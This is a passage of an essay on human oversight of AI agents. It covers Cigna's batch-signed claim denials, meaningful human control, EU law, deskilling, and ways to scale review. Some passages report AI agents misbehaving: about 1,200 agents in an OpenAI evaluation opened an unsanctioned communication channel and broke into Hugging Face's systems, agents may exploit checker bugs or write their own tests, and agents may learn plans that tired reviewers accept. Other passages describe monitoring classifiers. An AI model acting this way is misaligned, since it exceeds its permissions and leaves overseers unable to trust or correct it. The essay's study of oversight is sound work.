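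Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Day also alleged that speed helped determine raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors. Day retired in 2022 after the company put her on a performance improvement program, according to Newser's *Whistleblower Calls Out Health Insurer Cigna* (2024). This is one person's account of a dispute with her employer, but if it is accurate, she suffered for reviewing carefully, and her colleagues could see that.

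Blame can have the same effect without any quota. Suppose an engineer thinks an agent's change to a database has a 10 percent chance of doing $50,000 of damage. Checking it would delay the project by a day, at a cost of $1,000. The expected damage is $5,000, so the company should want the check. But everyone will know who caused the delay, whereas if the database fails, most people will blame the agent or whoever set it up. The engineer may reasonably conclude that approving the change is safer for them.

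### Cigna's doctors and 300,000 denials

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it was not "medically necessary". One of the company's medical directors had signed the denial letter. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the same director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

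Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company listed the illnesses for which it would cover certain tests and treatments, and software flagged claims that didn't match the list. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Because the doctors were approving refusals to pay, a careless approval hurt the patient and saved the company money.

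In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the same claims would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to keep 78 doctors busy full time for the two months.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said that denying a claim after a normal review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, less than a proper review would have cost.

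A doctor who never opens the file can't tell a wrong denial from a right one, so this appears to be pure rubber-stamping. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that it identified claims for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful. If the list was good, most of the denials may still have been correct, but that would be due to whoever wrote the list and not to the doctors who signed.

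Signing in bulk also meant that Cigna relied on patients to find the mistakes. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. But Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal PxDx denials, and PBS News Hour reports that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of the 49 million denials that health insurers issued in 2021.

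Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that nobody is refused care, because the review happens after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) includes a later statement in which the company added that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, that other insurers use similar reviews, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". The software does seem to have been a simple matching rule, so rubber-stamping evidently doesn't require sophisticated software.

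Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The most important ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. He also removed three patients from the rest of the case because Cigna presented evidence that PxDx had never handled their claims, and they had none to the contrary. But he let the others argue that Cigna had broken its duty to plan members, whose plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

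Cigna had argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. Drozd replied that the plan's plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of a California law that reserves such denials for qualified health professionals. He wrote that the doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

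In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two patients were still pursuing the case in August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

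Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* points out that patients in such cases have trouble proving that a machine made the decision. A doctor's signature looks the same whether or not the doctor read the file.

### When is rubber-stamping harmless?

No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. This automatic approval does no harm, because Parliament has already examined the bill and everyone knows that the monarch won't examine it. Rubber-stamping an agent's work can also be harmless if someone else has actually checked the work, or if it is easy to undo.

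It can also be rational when nobody else has checked. A check is worth making if

chance of harm × share of harm the check would catch × cost of the harm > cost of the check.

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes, worth $5, checking each request and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, checking pays only when the harm would cost more than about $5,600. Overwriting a draft will rarely do that much damage, but sending the wrong contract to 8,000 dental practices easily could. If the reviewer is so tired that they catch only 13.6 percent, the threshold rises to about $37,000, so an exhausted reviewer's checks are often not worth making.

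People seem to follow this logic to some extent. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI, looked more closely when the stakes were high, and some deliberately didn't evaluate low-priority work. But they also checked less when they were in a hurry or found the task boring, which has nothing to do with the risk. One participant started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Waiting for a failure like this is a reasonable way to learn, but it's too risky when the first failure could be a deleted customer database.

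Even an approval that examines nothing leaves a record of what happened and when, which helps to trace a fault later. It also makes a particular person answerable. That may encourage them to look more carefully, but if they have no time to look, it only gives the company someone to blame. Finally, it gives someone a chance to stop the work. 143 of Anthropic's testers did refuse, and a reviewer who normally approves everything can still refuse when a colleague has just told them about a problem.

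The harm can outweigh these benefits if other people mistake the approval for a real check. Suppose an engineer would normally test an agent's changes and catch 60 percent of the harmful ones. If the engineer stops testing because a manager now approves every change, and the manager catches 13.6 percent, more harmful changes get through than before the company added the manager's review.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified plans that a tired person will accept. They describe this as a possible feedback loop but haven't shown that it is happening.

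## When human control is meaningful

A doctor who signs 50 insurance denials in ten seconds influences almost none of those decisions, despite taking part in all of them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a similar worry about soldiers, and in the 2010s they began to demand "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but it had no precise meaning. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely, in a way that would also work outside the military. They point out that someone "in the loop" may only be pushing a button by reflex when a light goes on.

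### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, know that they should go out, and stay indoors anyway. They have a good reason to go out, but it doesn't affect what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to people and machines that act together, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

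The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. If those reasons or facts were different, the system's behavior would change to fit them. A good record isn't enough, because a system can be right by accident. In one of their examples, software learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but it did this well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

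The reasons can belong to someone other than the person using the system. A self-driving car should obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, even if its owner interprets them differently. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, which is why the commander is guilty. But someone has to decide which reasons are relevant, so people can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is under control. If an agent raises prices for the dental practices least likely to leave, it responds to the reasons of the company's owners, not the dentists'.

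The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This condition can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Companies that buy AI agents could easily have the same problem. The vendor's engineers may know that the agent sometimes invents figures in long tables, while the finance director who signs the accounts believes that every figure comes from the ledger.

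Tracing also helps to find someone to blame after an accident, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven care more about preventing accidents. A person who knows how a system can fail, and knows that they will have to answer for the failure, has the means and the motive to prevent it.

### What a reviewer needs

Many companies rely on a reviewer to provide this control. For the tracking condition to hold, the reviewer must refuse a bad proposal because it is bad. That takes five things:

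- information about what the proposal will do and how the system tends to fail;
- time to consider it;
- the competence to recognize the fault;
- the power to refuse;
- no penalty for refusing.

A reviewer needs all five at once. If each is in place nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the reviewer stops 0.9^5, or 59 percent, of bad proposals. If the reviewer has enough time for only one proposal in ten, the figure drops to 6.6 percent, and training that made the reviewer's competence perfect would raise it only to 7.3 percent. The five aren't fully independent, since a reviewer with more time can look up missing information, but the calculation explains why companies get so little from training reviewers who have no time to use what they learned.

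The last requirement is the easiest to overlook because job descriptions don't mention it. Debby Day, a doctor at Cigna, said she suffered for taking the time to check.

### Control without approving each act

A thermostat turns the heating on and off all winter without anyone approving each change. The owner still controls the temperature of the house, because they set the thermostat to 20 degrees, understand what it does, and can change the setting. If somebody puts the sensor next to the oven, the bedrooms get cold whenever someone bakes. The owner then no longer controls the temperature of the bedrooms, even though the thermostat works as designed and they still have full authority over it.

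A well-briefed deputy can respond to many more reasons. Suppose a manager tells a deputy what a project is for, how much it may cost and which customers she must keep. The deputy then makes 200 decisions without her and calls her about three. She has given up real authority over the 200, yet they could depend on her reasons more than if she had approved each one unread. By contrast, most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so they had little control despite giving many approvals.

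Military ethicists disagree about what human control of an attack requires. Some, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that commanders keep control if they follow proper procedures when they plan an attack and choose the weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person to be close to the act in space or time. But they doubt that procedures are enough, because a commander can follow every step and still not understand what an autonomous weapon will do. They also note that changing a system's surroundings can sometimes make it controllable. For example, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be acceptable on a road without cyclists.

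In a company, a good briefing can therefore replace many approvals, but only while it stays accurate. If the manager's most important customer changes and she forgets to mention it, the deputy will go on protecting the wrong one. An agent that works only from its written instructions won't hear the news at lunch, as a human deputy might, so somebody has to keep those instructions up to date.

### Where the law draws the line

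European law has tried to distinguish real human decisions from nominal ones since before AI agents existed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the outcome.

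Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which the GDPR's supervisory board endorsed in 2018, a company cannot avoid the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign what the computer decided. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it answered only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have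 a gap, because the agency would have no duty to explain a score that the lender couldn't explain.

Under the judgment, what matters is therefore real authority, not just formal authority. Its weakness is the word "strongly", which national courts have to apply to each case. A lender that refuses everyone with a low score may be following the score automatically, or it may have examined each applicant and reached the same conclusion. Lawyers will need better evidence than how often the lender's decisions match the scores, such as what happened when an applicant had an unusually good explanation for a low score.

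The European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, campaigned against the change, and its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) says the proposal would have weakened a prohibition that has limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states then left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

The EU's AI Act puts the duty on those who build and use AI systems. Its rules on oversight cover "high-risk" systems, for example those that companies use to select job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out with the amendments of 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must normally confirm an identification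 separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds duties for organizations that use high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the wording on who may act as an overseer. Here is how the two articles compare with the five requirements:

| Requirement | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
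| Time | No explicit rule, though overseers must have "the necessary support" |
| Competence | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training |
| Power to refuse | Overseers can override the system or stop it, and must have the authority to do so |
| No penalty for refusing | No explicit rule |

The two gaps matter because they seem to be what went wrong at Cigna. Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. That is a modest requirement, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

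The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A vendor that has sold a model of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling that model to private firms without meeting the new rules until it changes the design significantly. An agent that writes invoicing software probably isn't high-risk, so most of what companies' agents do will fall outside Article 14.

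### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security, and governments adopt faulty algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. Officials and vendors can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Hindi's *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) also quotes Green as saying that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

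Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office decide 10,000 claims a year and get 500 wrong. A vendor offers an algorithm that would get 1,000 wrong. The office would not let it decide alone, and buys it only because the vendor promises that a person will review every decision. The reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, which leaves 800. That is fewer than the algorithm would make alone, but the public now gets 300 more wrong decisions a year than it did before the office bought the algorithm.

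One reply is that the office erred by buying the algorithm without measuring its results. If the algorithm had made 300 errors and the reviewers had cut them to 240, the review would have been worth keeping. Human overseers can also do things that error rates don't capture, such as listening to a claimant or noticing that the law has changed.

Green's remedy fits this reply fairly well. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. This would have stopped the purchase in the example. It would be harder to apply to AI agents, which companies use for new tasks every week, and a public body can rubber-stamp a justification as easily as a caseworker can a claim. But his main point still holds, that nobody should accept a risky system on the grounds that a person will check it unless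 they know how many errors that person catches.

### The ironies of automation

A reviewer who meets all five requirements today may not meet them in three years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about the operators of factories, power plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator must then watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it doesn't.

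Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing lately, which they used to learn by running it. The system tends to fail when something unusual has happened, so operators face the hardest cases with little preparation. Bainbridge observed that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

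She also argued that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person can't check it in real time by the same method. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents stop looking for evidence, comparing explanations and building up knowledge through their own work, and that supervision requires these abilities. Some experienced developers already treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work.

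They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They respond that people need the same fading abilities to judge an explanation, and that a fluent one may increase misplaced trust. A third is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. They answer that nobody has shown this yet.

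The first reply is only partly convincing, because people have learned to supervise things that act, including employees. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues offer is also uneven. Much of it comes from self-reports, and they cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A brain may well do less when a tool does the work, as legs do less in a car, but this doesn't prove that the person has lost an ability. Proving that requires testing how well the person does without the tool.

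### How much skill do people lose?

The best-known study to do this with experienced professionals is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

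The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise alike, then in about 60 of every 1,000 people the doctors missed growths they would have found earlier.

The study had no comparison group of clinics that never used the AI, so something else may explain the result. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have gotten used to the AI alerting them and looked less carefully when it was off. That would harm patients just as much, but a company could probably correct a habit faster than it could rebuild a skill.

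Research on airline pilots shows in more detail which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for oversight, which consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking. But the study couldn't compare the pilots' performance with how they had flown earlier in their careers, so some may never have been good at these tasks.

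Some evidence suggests that people can learn from working with AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support workers who received suggested replies from an AI assistant. When the assistant unexpectedly stopped working, those who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The assistant was trained on the conversations of the company's best workers, and its users saw many good examples because they read each suggestion and decided whether to send it. Someone who receives a finished product from an agent sees much less of how to do the work.

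The way people use AI also matters when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those with AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that reviewers of agents' code need. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write everything. The experiment was small and covered a single short session, but its random assignment makes it stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study.

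Together, these studies make it likely that AI slows learning when it replaces the learner's own effort. For experts, they support only the weaker conclusion that vigilance may decline before skill does. None measured whether people who supervise agents get worse at supervising.

### Where future reviewers come from

If people learn to judge work mainly by doing it, a company that stops hiring beginners will later run short of reviewers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a second threat to the supply of reviewers, the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their own knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

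Suppose a profession has 100 senior reviewers, and 10 percent of them leave each year. Ten juniors become seniors each year after five years of training, which keeps the number of seniors at 100. Companies then cut junior hiring by two thirds, about as much as the juniors' share of new technical staff fell at Anthropic. The number of seniors doesn't change for five years, because the juniors already in training continue to move up. After that, only 3.3 juniors become seniors each year. Ten years after the cut, 73 seniors are left, and after 15 years, 57. The number eventually settles at 33. If companies notice the shortage in the tenth year and immediately double junior hiring, the first extra seniors will arrive in the fifteenth.

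A single company has little reason to prevent this. It pays for a junior's mistakes for five years, and then a competitor can hire the trained senior away. Each company may therefore hope that others will do the training.

The shortage might never come, though. The profession may need only 33 seniors if agents reliably check most of one another's work. Juniors may also learn in other ways, as pilots do in simulators. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to provide practice that helps people reach mastery sooner. An agent could give a trainee 50 realistic faulty contracts in a week, while ordinary work might offer two a year. It is unknown whether this practice produces the same judgment as work with real consequences.

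To test whether automating junior work leaves people less able to catch errors, researchers could give the same work, with planted errors, to two groups with equal years of experience, one trained before their companies adopted agents and one trained after. If the later group caught fewer errors, and the difference was largest at companies that had automated the most junior work, that would be strong evidence of a loss. Higher pay for seniors wouldn't be, because companies might simply want more of them. The number of junior posts isn't enough either, since it shows how many people enter training but not how good they become. A company could start such a test now by recording how many planted errors its current reviewers catch, so that it can compare the next generation with them.

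### A reviewer who couldn't have done the work

Suppose one of the owners of the dental invoicing company reviews every change that agents make to the software. She has a whole day for each change and can refuse any of them without anyone complaining, but she can't program, so she can't judge the code herself. As agents take on harder work and fewer people learn to do it themselves, more reviewers will be in her position.

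The owner still has some control, because people can often judge work that they couldn't do. A diner can tell that the soup is too salty, and the owner can compare 200 invoices with totals that she has worked out by hand. She may also notice things that a programmer would miss, such as a reminder rude enough to make dentists cancel their subscriptions. The tracking condition holds for faults like these because she would refuse a bad change and accept a good one.

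Other faults don't show up in anything she can examine. If 60 of every 100 harmful changes produce visibly wrong results and she catches 90 percent of these, she stops 54. She would approve the 40 with no visible fault no matter how long she studied them, and they might include a security hole that exposes patients' records. Even if she is conscientious, she is rubber-stamping these changes. An explanation from the agent would help only if she could tell whether it was true.

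Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot in a similar situation. Pilots can't inspect every part of a modern plane, so they rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. The pilot's duty is to check beforehand that the plane will let them do what they ought to do, or to have others check. If the pilot has done this and a part still fails, responsibility may lie with whoever designed or maintained it. Likewise, the owner could pay an independent programmer to look for security holes. The company would then have meaningful control over both kinds of fault, although neither person would have it alone.

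The case gets harder when no programmer can follow the change either. The tracing condition might still hold, because it requires someone to understand what the system can do and its possible effects, not every line it writes. The owner could know from past results that one change in 500 goes badly wrong, decide to accept that risk, and answer for it. She would control whether the company uses the agent and for what, but not the contents of each change. Her signature on a change would add nothing to that earlier decision, and if patients' records leaked, she would have to defend relying on the agent, not her review.

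## Making a limited number of human decisions go further

An owner who has decided how many bad changes she will accept may not need to approve every change. Slow human decisions may therefore not have to hold agents back, if people make only the decisions that matter. There are several ways to do this, and each depends on an assumption about the work that is sometimes false.

### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

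A company can let agents take any action that is easy to undo, and ask people to review only actions that are both serious and irreversible. An agent can rewrite a help page without permission because the company keeps the old version, but it needs permission to email 8,000 dental practices because the emails can't be unsent.

Sorting out which requests need human review can greatly reduce waiting. Suppose agents make 60 requests an hour and a reviewer can settle ten. If 85 percent go ahead without review, nine an hour reach the reviewer, and each takes an average of an hour from arrival to answer. If 95 percent go ahead, only three an hour reach the reviewer, and the average falls to less than nine minutes.

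Relying on undo assumes that it works and that somebody notices the mistake in time. If a company deletes its backups after 30 days, it can't use them to fix an error found on day 40. Actions that are easy to reverse one at a time can also be impractical to reverse in bulk. If agents have changed 5,000 customer records and sent three months of invoices based on the changes, fixing the mistake may cost more than living with it.

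Whoever does the sorting has a lot of authority, because they decide what other people never see. Anthropic now gives much of this job to AI. Its coding agent has an "auto mode", in which other models block actions they classify as dangerous and let the rest run without human approval. One layer scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions, and another checks what it does. In the experiment where testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, Anthropic found that auto mode caught 89 percent of them.

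Auto mode is a large improvement on the testers, who let through about 86 dangerous commands in 100, but Willison points out that it still lets through 11. The gain could disappear if people respond by using agents more, since a company that ran eight times as many would let through about as many dangerous commands as before. The classifier's developers also can't know every customer's business. Deleting a certain database may be routine at one company and a disaster at another, so each company still has to describe what it considers grave.

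Some people keep control by interrupting agents instead of approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes research in which experienced users let the agent run longer but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. Interrupting only works while they are watching, so it probably saves less attention than it seems to.

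In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software developer Osmani (2026) sorts work by how much thought it needs. Osmani leaves isolated tasks to agents in the background and reviews several in one sitting, because it takes minutes to get back into a half-forgotten task. For tasks "where the judgement is the work", such as a strange bug or the design of a system, Osmani warns against doing several at once.

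### Deciding once

A rule can replace many separate approvals. Suppose the invoicing company gets 200 refund requests a month, and each takes six minutes to approve. If the owners let agents refund up to $100 without asking, and 180 of the requests fall under that limit, they save 18 hours a month. Even if the rule takes them three hours to write, they recover that time within about a week.

But the owners can only write the rule for cases they can imagine. A customer may learn the limit and split a $300 claim into three. Or a software fault may overcharge all 8,000 practices by $90, and the agents may correctly refund $720,000 without telling anyone that something is wrong. The owners could reduce this risk by limiting the daily total as well as each refund, and by setting a date to review the rule.

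A bad rule also produces the same error every time it applies, whereas a tired person's errors vary from day to day. Cigna's list of illnesses was a rule, and any gap in it could have led to the same wrong denial for thousands of patients. But correcting a rule once fixes all the later cases.

Approving a plan instead of each step saves time in a similar way. If a job has 40 steps and each takes three minutes to approve, approving them all takes two hours, while reading the plan might take 20 minutes. People also seem to pay more attention to plans, since Claude Code users reject them much more often than single commands. However, a plan describes what the agent intends to do, not everything that will happen. For example, a person might approve a plan to "remove duplicate customers", and the agent could then delete one of two practices that have the same name but are in different towns.

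Agents may also depart from the plan when they meet an obstacle. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation found an unsanctioned way to communicate and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had approved a plan to do this, and the breach lasted three days before OpenAI's security team realized that the company's own agents were responsible. Plan review therefore needs a way to detect departures from the plan that doesn't rely only on the agent to report them.

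### Checking a sample

People can also check a random sample instead of everything. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that a sample of n items includes at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of items are faulty, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million invoices as for 10,000, so sampling is one of the few kinds of checking that doesn't need more people as agents produce more. But if only one item in 10,000 is faulty, the chance falls to 3 percent. Raising it back to 95 percent would take about 30,000 checks, which at five minutes each is 2,500 hours instead of 25.

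Sampling therefore works well for common faults that each do little harm, such as a wrong tax code, but poorly for rare disasters, which the company will probably learn about from the damage. The figures also hold only if the reviewer recognizes every fault. A reviewer who recognizes only 60 percent of them would find at least one in the 300 items 84 percent of the time.

An experiment with AI-written software illustrates how little a sample without errors can prove. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write programs that decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, a standard exercise in research on software reliability. Of the 48 programs that passed 200 random tests, 21 failed at least once in a million more. Most of those 21 failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and a program that fails 400 times in a million has only about an 8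 percent chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests.

People can find serious problems more reliably if they know where to look. Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts, and one of them would ruin it. A random sample of 300 would include that contract 3 percent of the time. But if only the 300 largest contracts could do that much damage, someone who reads all of those will see it. It still makes sense to review some contracts at random, to measure how often agents make ordinary mistakes.

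### The proof that nobody read

If people can state exactly what they want, a computer can check all of the work instead of a sample. The most extreme example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI and released it on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At five seconds a line, one person would need almost 12 years of full-time work to read it. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

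The communities had to establish that the Lean statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly this statement, and that the proof was valid. Computers did nearly all the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs compared the theorem it proved with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers went through the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used an AI agent to run the checks, which covered 175,187 modules.

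People still had to judge whether the statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but this was a small job compared with reading the proof. The statements of what Alpöge proved fill only about twenty lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, and experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

It is easy to get a theorem's statement wrong in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so leaving out "positive" makes the statement false, because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean would reject any proof of that false statement, but it accepts a valid proof of a true theorem that isn't the one people wanted. OpenAI released 290 results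 with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

When the concepts are new to the library, people have much more to check. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The proof depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports no knowledge of anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The Riemann hypothesis was easier partly because people had already put so much work into Mathlib.

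People also have to trust the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in the number of bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner hasn't seen one do so without being asked. Breitner then built one of the checkers for the Riemann proof. This checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

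None of these checks can establish whether a theorem is worth proving. Mathematicians had agreed for generations that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, but they hardly have time to form a view on each of the 722 papers that OpenAI released at once. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a bad effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

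The value of a proof also depends on what people want from it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language. People who wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true now have the answer, but those who wanted to understand why have to wait. Lean can't check whether a proof offers insight.

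Companies can use the same approach for the parts of their work that they can define exactly. For example, the lines of an invoice must add up to the total, and a customer who has cancelled must not get another bill. Osmani recommends having agents prove the routine 80 percent of their work with tests or screenshots, so people can concentrate on the rest. But an agent that writes its own test also chooses what its work is checked against, so a person who has time to read only the test or the code should probably read the test.

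### When AI reviews AI

When nobody can write an exact standard for the work, a company can have one AI review another's output. This takes very little human time, but it helps less if the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the AI that did the work. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 of 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, about four faults get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, the second review catches nothing new and all 20 get through.

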